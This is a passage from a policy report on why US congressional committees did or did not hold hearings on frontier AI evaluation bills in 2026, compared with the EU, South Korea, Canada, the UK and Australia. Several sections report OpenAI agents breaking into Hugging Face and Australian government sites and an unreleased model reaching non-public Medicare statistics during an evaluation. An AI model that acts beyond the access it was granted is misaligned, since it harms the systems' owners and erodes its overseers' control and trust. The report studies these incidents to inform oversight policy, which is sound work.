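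Another argument for these hearings is that they are public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise the nine private "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer organised for senators in 2023. Technology executives had extraordinary access, the Senate released no full record, and the resulting report emphasised new funding. Hickok and Rotenberg believe the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills in that Congress. That is doubtful, because Blumenthal held public hearings that year and his licensing framework didn't become law either. Their criticism of the missing record is stronger. Anyone can still read what Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee about licensing in 2023 and compare it with his answer to Cruz, but nobody outside the room can do the same with what he and other executives said at the forums.

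Senate Democrats were due to choose their leader on December 1, and the Associated Press reported three days later that the question of a new committee was still open.

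## What companies, campaigners and the White House did to win or stop hearings

AI companies, investors, unions, safety groups and the President all tried to influence what Congress did about frontier AI in 2026. Most publicly asked Congress to pass a law or not to pass one, and few mentioned hearings. Their donations, letters and policy papers are good evidence of their positions on legislation but weaker evidence of what they wanted committee chairs to do about hearings.

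### What companies and campaigners wanted

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with his public warning. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and to do so before it adjourned. OpenAI emailed congressional offices a similar message the same day, according to IAPP. Lehane's post doesn't mention hearings.

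He wanted the rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, leaving out start-ups and most open models, which anyone can download. He argued partly on commercial grounds that people and governments won't adopt AI they don't trust. In Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter the industry's election spending, said some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is." But Lehane endorsed four California bills that day and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported all of them.

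Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed proposal in June. Developers would have to test their most capable models for four risks: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to bring in an outside evaluator, with access to its best models and unredacted risk reports. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The computing threshold would be 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in S. 2938, but the rules would apply only to companies with large AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic also wanted some way to block dangerous models and offered several options, such as requiring the agency to go to court first.

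Other supporters tended to back the bill closest to their own ideas. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, praised the FRONTIER Act on the day it was introduced because the bill would license such organisations. But Fathom also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, supported S. 2938, under which the government would run the tests. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcoming "rules of the road to protect the public".

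AI lab employees put pressure on their own companies as well as on Congress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. (A super PAC can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.) The couple gave half and withdrew the rest after a backlash, according to a New York Times report relayed by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes the withdrawal to pressure from OpenAI staff, citing internal Slack messages.

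Coxon's resignation also affected Congress, but perhaps less than some accounts suggest. People who knew about the Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor that his warning was the main motive for their bill, but Klobuchar had announced the plan on July 30, almost six weeks before Coxon resigned.

### Trading state laws for federal testing

President Trump has urged Congress to override state AI laws, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which came with no federal safety rules. An attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold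 some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, Broadband Breakfast reported.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 offered a three-year freeze on state laws in exchange for outside audits of the largest developers every six months. Both would expire together unless Congress renewed them. The day before the draft came out, OpenAI had published its own proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, summarised it as federal safety duties in exchange for preemption of state frontier laws, and thought it could be the minimum workable deal if the details were good.

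The trade appeals to companies because they would have one set of requirements to meet instead of several, and it also appeals to members of Congress who worry about China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the country should not fall behind through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Safety campaigners would get compulsory federal audits of frontier models for the first time. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

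A freeze on state laws can take effect quickly, but auditors need standards, licences and staff before they can examine anything. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for specifying preemption far more fully than testing methods, risk thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. If the audits in the June draft took two years to set up, they would run for only one year before expiring.

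OpenAI also has a fallback if Congress does nothing. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) argued that states could create a national standard by passing similar laws, as California, New York and Illinois had begun to do. If that works, OpenAI needs a federal deal less.

Democrats disagreed about the trade. Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined Trahan in backing the June draft, but the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

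| Group | Position on preemption | Source |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Congress should override state AI rules | Reuters |
| OpenAI | One national standard, with similar state laws until Congress acts | Lehane |
| Anthropic | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the functions that law covers | Anthropic |
| Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council | Supported the June draft | Hendrix |
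| Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic helps to fund | Against | Reuters |
| AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions | Against | MeriTalk |
| ARI | Against the freeze in the June draft | MeriTalk |

Republicans were divided too, since some of Trump's supporters had opposed his December order. Trahan's November version may win back Democrats but lose Obernolte. A chair who held a hearing on any of these versions would therefore risk a public argument within the majority party. Cox and McCubbins's theory predicts that chairs avoid such arguments. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned in August that lawmakers might let preemption derail legislation the country needed.

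### The President and the voluntary accord

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. The same day, in *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, Scalise, Johnson and other House Republican leaders called it a roadmap for Congress and promised to work on putting it into law. The group included Brett Guthrie, whose Energy and Commerce Committee received the FRONTIER Act four months later. The framework's priorities did not include frontier testing, so a hearing on the bill would have gone beyond the agenda Guthrie had endorsed. This is a better-documented explanation for his inaction than any donation, though there is no public evidence that the White House asked him to hold the bill back. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, had made the same promise, but his committee still approved other parts of the package in July.

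On September 14, Trump argued against new rules, saying that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The day before, Speaker Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reported. Johnson's argument is a reason to be careful about legislating, but also to hold hearings, where members can question the people who build the technology.

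The administration preferred voluntary testing arrangements that did not need Congress. In August the White House gave a few companies an outline of a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before wide release. More than two dozen advocates, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them, IAPP reported.

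On September 29, executives from six technology companies signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems. The Associated Press names Altman as OpenAI's signatory, while Reuters names Brockman. The accord is voluntary, so no agency can penalise a company for ignoring it.

The accord gave opponents of legislation something to cite the day before Hawley's hearing, but it is hard to identify a hearing that the accord stopped. Hawley went ahead with his, and no chair was reported to have scheduled a hearing on an evaluation bill before the signing.

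### Bipartisan sponsors and the new caucus

Regulating AI is popular with voters of both parties. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In an exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. General support for regulation also doesn't help a committee chair choose which of several competing bills to hear.

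Most of the main evaluation bills have sponsors from both parties; the main exception is the superintelligence ban. Bipartisan sponsorship therefore can't explain why some bills reached a markup and others didn't. It may still be close to a requirement, since Cruz has boasted about choosing bipartisan bills for a markup.

On September 15, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to work with committees and advance AI safeguards quickly. The signers, who included Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, noted that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and argued that Congress could not rely on companies' own tests and reports. Johnson then cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the pre-election recess started a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

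The same people helped form the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs, Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Moran is also a Republican, bringing the total to eight out of 29.

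The caucus brings together the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill and the superintelligence ban. It plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills and give members outside the responsible committees a way to contribute. After an AI incident, it would bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members, which could happen faster than a hearing.

So far, no chair is publicly known to have held a hearing on an evaluation bill because of its bipartisan sponsorship. The caucus has had little time to persuade one. Its most useful member may be Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee. Neither Guthrie nor Pallone, his likely successor as chair of Energy and Commerce, was a founding member.

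### Industry money and industry support

Leading the Future raised $125 million, including $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. By late October, groups that favoured looser AI rules had spent about $36 million and groups that favoured tighter rules about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026). Together, these groups accounted for about 2% of independent spending on congressional races.

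The best argument that this money keeps hearings off the calendar is that it could scare chairs away from the subject, even if none of them takes orders from a donor. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier safety law, and he lost his race for Congress. Other politicians could have concluded that the subject was politically dangerous. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the super PAC sought to "intimidate" lawmakers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A chair who felt intimidated could leave a bill off the agenda without having to explain why.

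But Public First Action spent $12 million supporting Bores, according to a review by The Lever that Truthout republished, so he did not lose for lack of money. In November most of the competitive candidates that Leading the Future backed also lost. The group had supported Obernolte in his June primary (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026), seven weeks before he introduced the FRONTIER Act. Leading the Future (2025) says it aims to elect candidates who will advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", so a hearing on a bill that limited state laws could suit it well. The GUARD Act also got through committee despite the industry's opposition.

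The Lever reviewed donations to the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission. The investor Ron Conway, a major backer of Leading the Future, and his wife gave $58,000 to Lofgren's campaign and fundraising committees. All five members were in the minority, so none could schedule a committee hearing in 2026. Lofgren and Pallone probably can from January, when any effect of the money on hearings would be easier to see. Lofgren joined the safety caucus, as did Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, but joining commits a member to very little.

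The evidence that industry support leads to hearings is also weak. OpenAI praised many parts of the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act had no reported hearing. None of the other main evaluation bills had one either in the three months after OpenAI called for mandatory rules, although the election recess took up much of that time. Cruz's May 2025 hearing is a better example of a chair giving companies a platform, but it did not consider an evaluation bill. Companies that want a law quickly may also prefer private negotiation to a hearing, where their opponents can testify.

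Private requests to chairs could matter more than any of this. The field experiment on donors and congressional offices suggests that donors get meetings more easily, but lobbying disclosures don't show what they ask for. Federal law requires lobbyists to report the issues they worked on and the chamber or agency they contacted, but not the member or the request. A lobbyist who asked Guthrie for a hearing and one who asked him not to hold one could therefore file identical reports. The public knows about OpenAI's emails of September 9 only because Punchbowl News saw one.

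## How other national parliaments take up the same proposals

A US committee chair can leave a bill on evaluating frontier models untouched until it expires. In many other democracies, the government writes most of the important bills and parliament normally sends each one to a committee, so the decision that matters most is whether ministers introduce a bill. The European Union, South Korea and Canada have all had bills with duties for developers of powerful AI models, and a committee took testimony on each. The United Kingdom and Australia have had no such government bill, so only committees that choose their own subjects have held hearings on frontier AI there.

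### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the text. The Parliament refers every proposal to a committee, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft its position. The EU treaties set no deadline for this first stage, so committees can be slow, but a chair who dislikes a proposal can't simply leave it off the agenda.

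A hearing is still optional. The Parliament's rules let a committee invite experts if it considers a hearing essential to its work and the Bureau, which runs the Parliament's administration, approves.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Several committees of the European Parliament claimed the bill, and the Parliament took until December to settle the dispute by assigning it jointly to the internal market and civil liberties committees, with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as their respective rapporteurs. Committees in the US Congress have similar disputes, but this one only delayed the bill.

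The joint committee held a public hearing on the proposal in March 2022. A separate special committee on AI, chaired by Tudorache, had been holding hearings since 2020 that were not tied to a bill. Members could therefore question experts both on AI in general and on the proposal.

Most of the duties for general-purpose models came after the Commission's proposal. The proposal classified AI systems by what people use them for, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for a model with many possible uses. National governments added general-purpose systems to their version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Parliament went further in June 2023, when it approved its own version by 499 votes to 28. That version would have required developers of "foundation models" to find and reduce foreseeable risks through testing, with independent experts involved.

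Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then worked out a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models, but the deal reached the next month kept binding rules. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, try to provoke harmful behaviour in tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

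The EU held a hearing on the bill that contains its binding evaluation duties, but the hearing took place 21 months before negotiators agreed on the threshold. No witnesses testified in the trilogues, and there is no public transcript of them. The senators who negotiated an AI bill in private in 2026 worked in much the same way, but had no earlier hearing on a text to build on.

### South Korea's hearing rule

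South Korea's National Assembly comes closest to making a hearing automatic. Under Article 58 of the National Assembly Act, a committee must hold a public hearing on any bill it examines that would create an entirely new law or completely rewrite an old one, unless it votes to skip the hearing. A chair who wants to avoid testimony therefore needs a majority of the committee to agree, while in Congress members usually need a majority to get testimony.

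The science and communications committee of South Korea's National Assembly held its hearing on AI legislation in September 2024. Members had introduced many overlapping AI bills, and in November the committee merged 19 of them into one. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on December 26, 2024, about three weeks after the president briefly imposed martial law. The act took effect in January 2026.

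The act covers industrial policy as well as safety. Developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as do S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. But companies carry out the assessments themselves, so the Korean law is closer to the risk-management parts of the FRONTIER Act than to the Energy Department testing in S. 2938.

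The hearing took place before the committee merged the bills. It satisfied the rule, but that doesn't show that anyone examined the computing threshold or asked whether developers can reliably assess their own models.

The rule makes it harder for a new law to pass without testimony, but it also doesn't oblige a committee to take up a bill, so a committee can let one die without a hearing. Korean legislators introduce about as many bills as members of Congress do, more than 25,000 in the four-year Assembly that ended in May 2024, and most expire. An earlier AI bill expired with that Assembly even though a subcommittee had approved it in February 2023.

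US Senate committees approved two AI bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the GUARD Act, without a reported hearing on their text. Under the Korean rule, the senators would have had to hold hearings or vote openly to skip them. The rule probably would not have helped S. 2938, because its committee never took it up.

### Canada's Bill C-27

In Canada's House of Commons, members vote on the principle of a bill at second reading and then send it to a committee. The committee usually hears witnesses before it goes through the text clause by clause. No rule requires it to hear them, but the practice is well established for major government bills. The parties on the committee negotiate over the witness list, and in a minority parliament the governing party can't outvote the others.

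Canada's government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. It combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. The bill passed second reading in April 2023 and went to the industry and technology committee.

The committee began its hearings that September with François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, who announced that the government would amend its own bill. Opposition members objected that witnesses couldn't comment usefully on amendments they hadn't seen. Champagne described the changes in a letter in October and sent the wording of the AI amendments in late November. They included a requirement that developers of general-purpose systems assess foreseeable harms and test the measures they took against those harms.

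The committee heard dozens of witnesses over several months. Those who appeared in the autumn testified about an AI law that the government was still rewriting, while later witnesses could respond to the new text. In February 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who had testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee the year before, urged members to act quickly. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also testified that month.

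After the hearings, the committee started voting on clauses in April 2024 but got stuck on the privacy part, especially a proposed tribunal to hear appeals. It hadn't reached the AI part when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025, which ended the session and killed the bill. The AI rules might have got further in a separate bill. Obernolte and Trahan later split up their draft to avoid this kind of problem.

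After Canada's 2025 election, the House ethics committee opened a study of the challenges AI poses and how to regulate it. The committee had no government AI bill before it at the start, so its sessions were the Canadian equivalent of non-legislative hearings. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, had said he would not simply bring the old act back.

### The British bill that never came

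In the British Parliament, a bill on testing frontier models would probably get a hearing if ministers introduced it in the House of Commons. After the Commons approves the principle of a bill, it normally goes to a public bill committee, which examines each clause. Since 2007, these committees have usually begun by questioning witnesses when considering a government bill that started in the Commons. A private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not a minister, normally gets no evidence session at this stage.

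Labour's 2024 election manifesto, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for the session, repeated the promise in weaker language. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

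In November 2023, nine companies voluntarily agreed to submit their frontier models to government evaluators. A main purpose of the planned bill was to make such testing compulsory before release (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. By March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, doubted that he would. Her committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism of European AI rules explained the delay. Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. This may be true, but the government was also trying to attract AI investment and had its own reasons to avoid new rules.

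The planned bill was also narrow. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, included no AI bill. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI only as a minor part of other plans, such as a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. When members of the House of Lords pressed for regulation on June 4, the government pointed to that bill, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

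Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by overriding or disabling the human authorities responsible for it. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build one. The bill resembles the American superintelligence ban more than the bills on testing, although officials would need some evaluation to recognise a banned system.

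Parliament set November 13 for the bill's second reading, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress because the government did not support it. Private members' bills compete for a few Fridays a year. If one doesn't get debating time, a single MP can stop it by calling out an objection. Sobel's position was a little like Hawley's, because he chaired a committee with an interest in AI, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but did not control his bill's timetable.

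### What British select committees chose to examine

Select committees examine subjects rather than bills, and each chooses its own inquiries. MPs elect most of the Commons chairs by secret ballot of the whole House, so a chair owes the post less to party leaders than a chair in Congress does. The government normally has to answer a committee's report within two months, but it can reject every recommendation.

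UK parliamentary committees have studied the testing of frontier models repeatedly since 2023. In February 2024 the Lords communications committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, although it thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated (summarised in Society for Computers & Law, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). That May, the Commons technology committee found that the government's new AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. The companies had promised access only six months earlier, so the finding was early evidence that the voluntary system wasn't working as planned.

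The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both chambers, took up AI more broadly. On February 4, 2026, it questioned three regulators, none of which can approve or refuse a new AI product (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). The regulators said they lacked money more than legal powers, and they preferred a body that coordinates existing regulators to a single new regulator. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the Lords, compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator. Three weeks later, the committee questioned the AI minister, Meta and Microsoft on subjects including existential risk (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*).

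The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on September 14. It recommended an AI bill and a single independent oversight body, against the regulators' preference. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, points out that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that the renamed AI Security Institute has no statutory power. The committee wanted some high-risk systems to require advance approval. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, its proposed bans also covered developing very powerful AI, such as superintelligence.

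Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Testing was one item on a long list, so the inquiry is weaker evidence of interest in frontier models than its recommendations suggest. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's reply passed without any commitments.

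### Four companies in front of MPs

The Commons business committee came much closer to holding a hearing on the American proposals. On July 8, three ministers testified in what its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, called the "final panel" of an inquiry into AI and the workforce, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days later. The committee hadn't yet published its report, so it could add another session without starting a new inquiry.

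On September 22 the committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with ten questions and invited them to appear on October 13. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs would ask whether companies should have to submit models to independent safety tests before release, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. In his letter, Byrne cited recent warnings by industry leaders and whistleblowers as a reason for the hearing.

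Britain was slower than the United States. The British hearing took place 84 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in and 35 days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, compared with 71 and 22 days for Hawley's. Byrne gave the companies three weeks' notice, however, and all four sent someone. OpenAI received Hawley's invitation five days before his hearing, and Altman declined it. The longer notice may explain the difference, but the British committee also asked for a company representative, while Hawley wanted the chief executive.

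Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that four former employees and several senior officials also testified. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic told MPs that the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI agreed that some should be, starting with those on incident reports. Google DeepMind's Owen Larter said his company's priority was working on standards, and Meta's Rob Sherman noted that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors. This disagreement was hard to see in Washington, where the companies mostly made their case in policy papers and private meetings.

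Byrne told Wired afterwards that he had wanted the session to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. That suggests he had already reached a conclusion, which fits the theory that chairs use hearings to take positions. The session was still informative. Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute, acknowledged that the institute can't block the release of a model it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

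As a counterexample, Duff Gordon said OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't refuse enough requests and its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions, had not progressed enough (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). This shows that a company can act on its own evaluations without a law, but not how many models companies have released after similar results, which compulsory outside tests would help to establish.

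The committee published its report in November and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises ten gaps the committee identified, including the lack of legal access to models and of independent checks on developers' claims. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent verification, pause risky training and block releases. It also wanted the safeguards to apply during development, much as Hobbhahn had urged US senators in September.

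Ministers had shifted their position slightly by then. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering whether to use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that any duty to report might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as a water company, and not on AI developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

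The Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on AI on November 30. Prime ministers appear there a few times a year by convention, so no chair had to persuade him to come. He said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks and announced a cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He offered developers help from the AI Security Institute with independent evaluations. He told the chairs that AI that improves itself had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)).

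### Australia and the Medicare portal

In Australia, the Senate decides which bills go to a committee for inquiry. Its Selection of Bills Committee, made up largely of party whips, recommends a list each sitting week, and the Senate votes on it. A senator can also move to refer a bill directly. Because governments rarely have a Senate majority, the opposition and smaller parties can often send a bill to a committee against the government's wishes. The committee usually invites written submissions and decides whether to hold a public hearing.

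This would be a fairly easy route to a hearing for a bill on frontier models, but the government hasn't introduced such a bill. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including testing, but its December 2025 national AI plan relied on existing laws instead.

The Australian Senate had already examined the idea through a select committee on adopting AI, which it created on March 26, 2024 (Australian Senate, *Terms of Reference*). The committee held public hearings between May and September, and its November report recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*). The committee also recommended that the law treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, with stricter testing, and complained that large technology companies had avoided its questions (TechRepublic, *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta,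 and Google LLMs as High Risk*). The government did not respond until April 2026.

Australia's Parliament created another committee on August 20, 2026, with members from both chambers. The opposition proposed it and the Labor government agreed, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Its mandate covered national security, productivity, living standards and whether existing laws were adequate. A campaign page on GetUp objected that people had only 16 working days to send submissions on 14 terms of reference, and suggested that the two main parties had already settled the findings. The complaint about the deadline is reasonable, but the page offers no evidence that the findings were already settled.

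In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached several government websites in June. The new committee questioned the company in Sydney on October 6, less than two weeks later. It could act this quickly because it already existed, dealt only with AI and had begun taking evidence. This is good support for the argument that a select committee on AI would help Congress respond to incidents, although members of Congress also faced an election campaign.

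Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States for an Australian inquiry and began by apologizing. During an evaluation on June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics in a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly listed address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). The company said the model had not accessed personal health records.

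Committee chair Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone. He accepted that the breach might have gone unnoticed if the company hadn't reported it. He said OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Hawley's witnesses could not give senators such a figure because none of them worked for the company.

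Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome mandatory breach reporting, which the government was considering. The hearing dealt with one incident and what a company should disclose afterwards. It did not consider a bill, and reports of it include no proposal for outside evaluators to test models before release. But the breach happened during an evaluation, so the committee was also looking at whether developers can test their models safely.

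### What five cases can and cannot show

The United Kingdom has two rows in the table because its bill committees and select committees work differently.

| Parliament | Who decides | Is a hearing the default? | Did evaluation rules get one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The committee that receives the Commission's proposal | No, but committee examination is | Yes, on the AI Act in March 2022, before negotiators settled the duties for general-purpose models |
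| South Korea | The committee, which must vote to skip a hearing | Yes, for new laws it examines | Yes, in September 2024, before the committee merged the bills |
| Canada | The House sends the bill to committee, and the committee picks witnesses | By practice, not by rule | Yes, in 2023 and 2024, partly before the government's amendments were public |
| United Kingdom, public bill committees | The government, by introducing a bill | Usually, if the bill starts in the Commons | No, because there was no government bill |
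| United Kingdom, select committees | Each committee | No | On the subject, in October 2026, but not on a bill |
| Australia | The Senate refers bills, and committees decide on hearings | No | No, only hearings on the subject and on an incident |

Three of the five legislatures had a government-backed bill or, in South Korea, a group of members' bills that the committee combined, and all three took testimony on the legislation. The other two had no such bill and took no such testimony. This limited evidence suggests that committees normally hold a hearing once they take up a major AI bill, and that when there is no hearing, a common reason is that the government chose not to introduce a bill. In Congress, by contrast, at least five evaluation bills were available for a hearing at the end of 2026.

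This comparison can't show how much difference the hearing rules make. South Korea has the strongest rule, but the EU and Canada held hearings without one. All three bills had strong backing, so committees might well have heard witnesses on them under any rules. Measuring the effect would require similar AI bills considered under different rules in the same country, or a record of Korean committees voting to skip hearings on comparable bills.

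The five cases also influenced one another, so they provide fewer than five independent tests. British ministers reportedly delayed their bill because of American opposition, and Korean legislators wrote theirs while the EU was finishing the AI Act. In all five, committees have looked at frontier AI in some form, so the cases provide little evidence about parliaments that have ignored it.

Congress could adopt some of these rules more easily than others. Its chambers could require a vote before a committee skips a hearing on a new regulatory law, as South Korea does, or create a committee for AI alone, as Australia did. Neither change would give the President's party a reason to support an evaluation bill. A British or Canadian government normally controls enough of the timetable to bring its own bill to a committee, but an American president has to rely on a committee chair to schedule a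 hearing.

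## What hearings change in the law that follows

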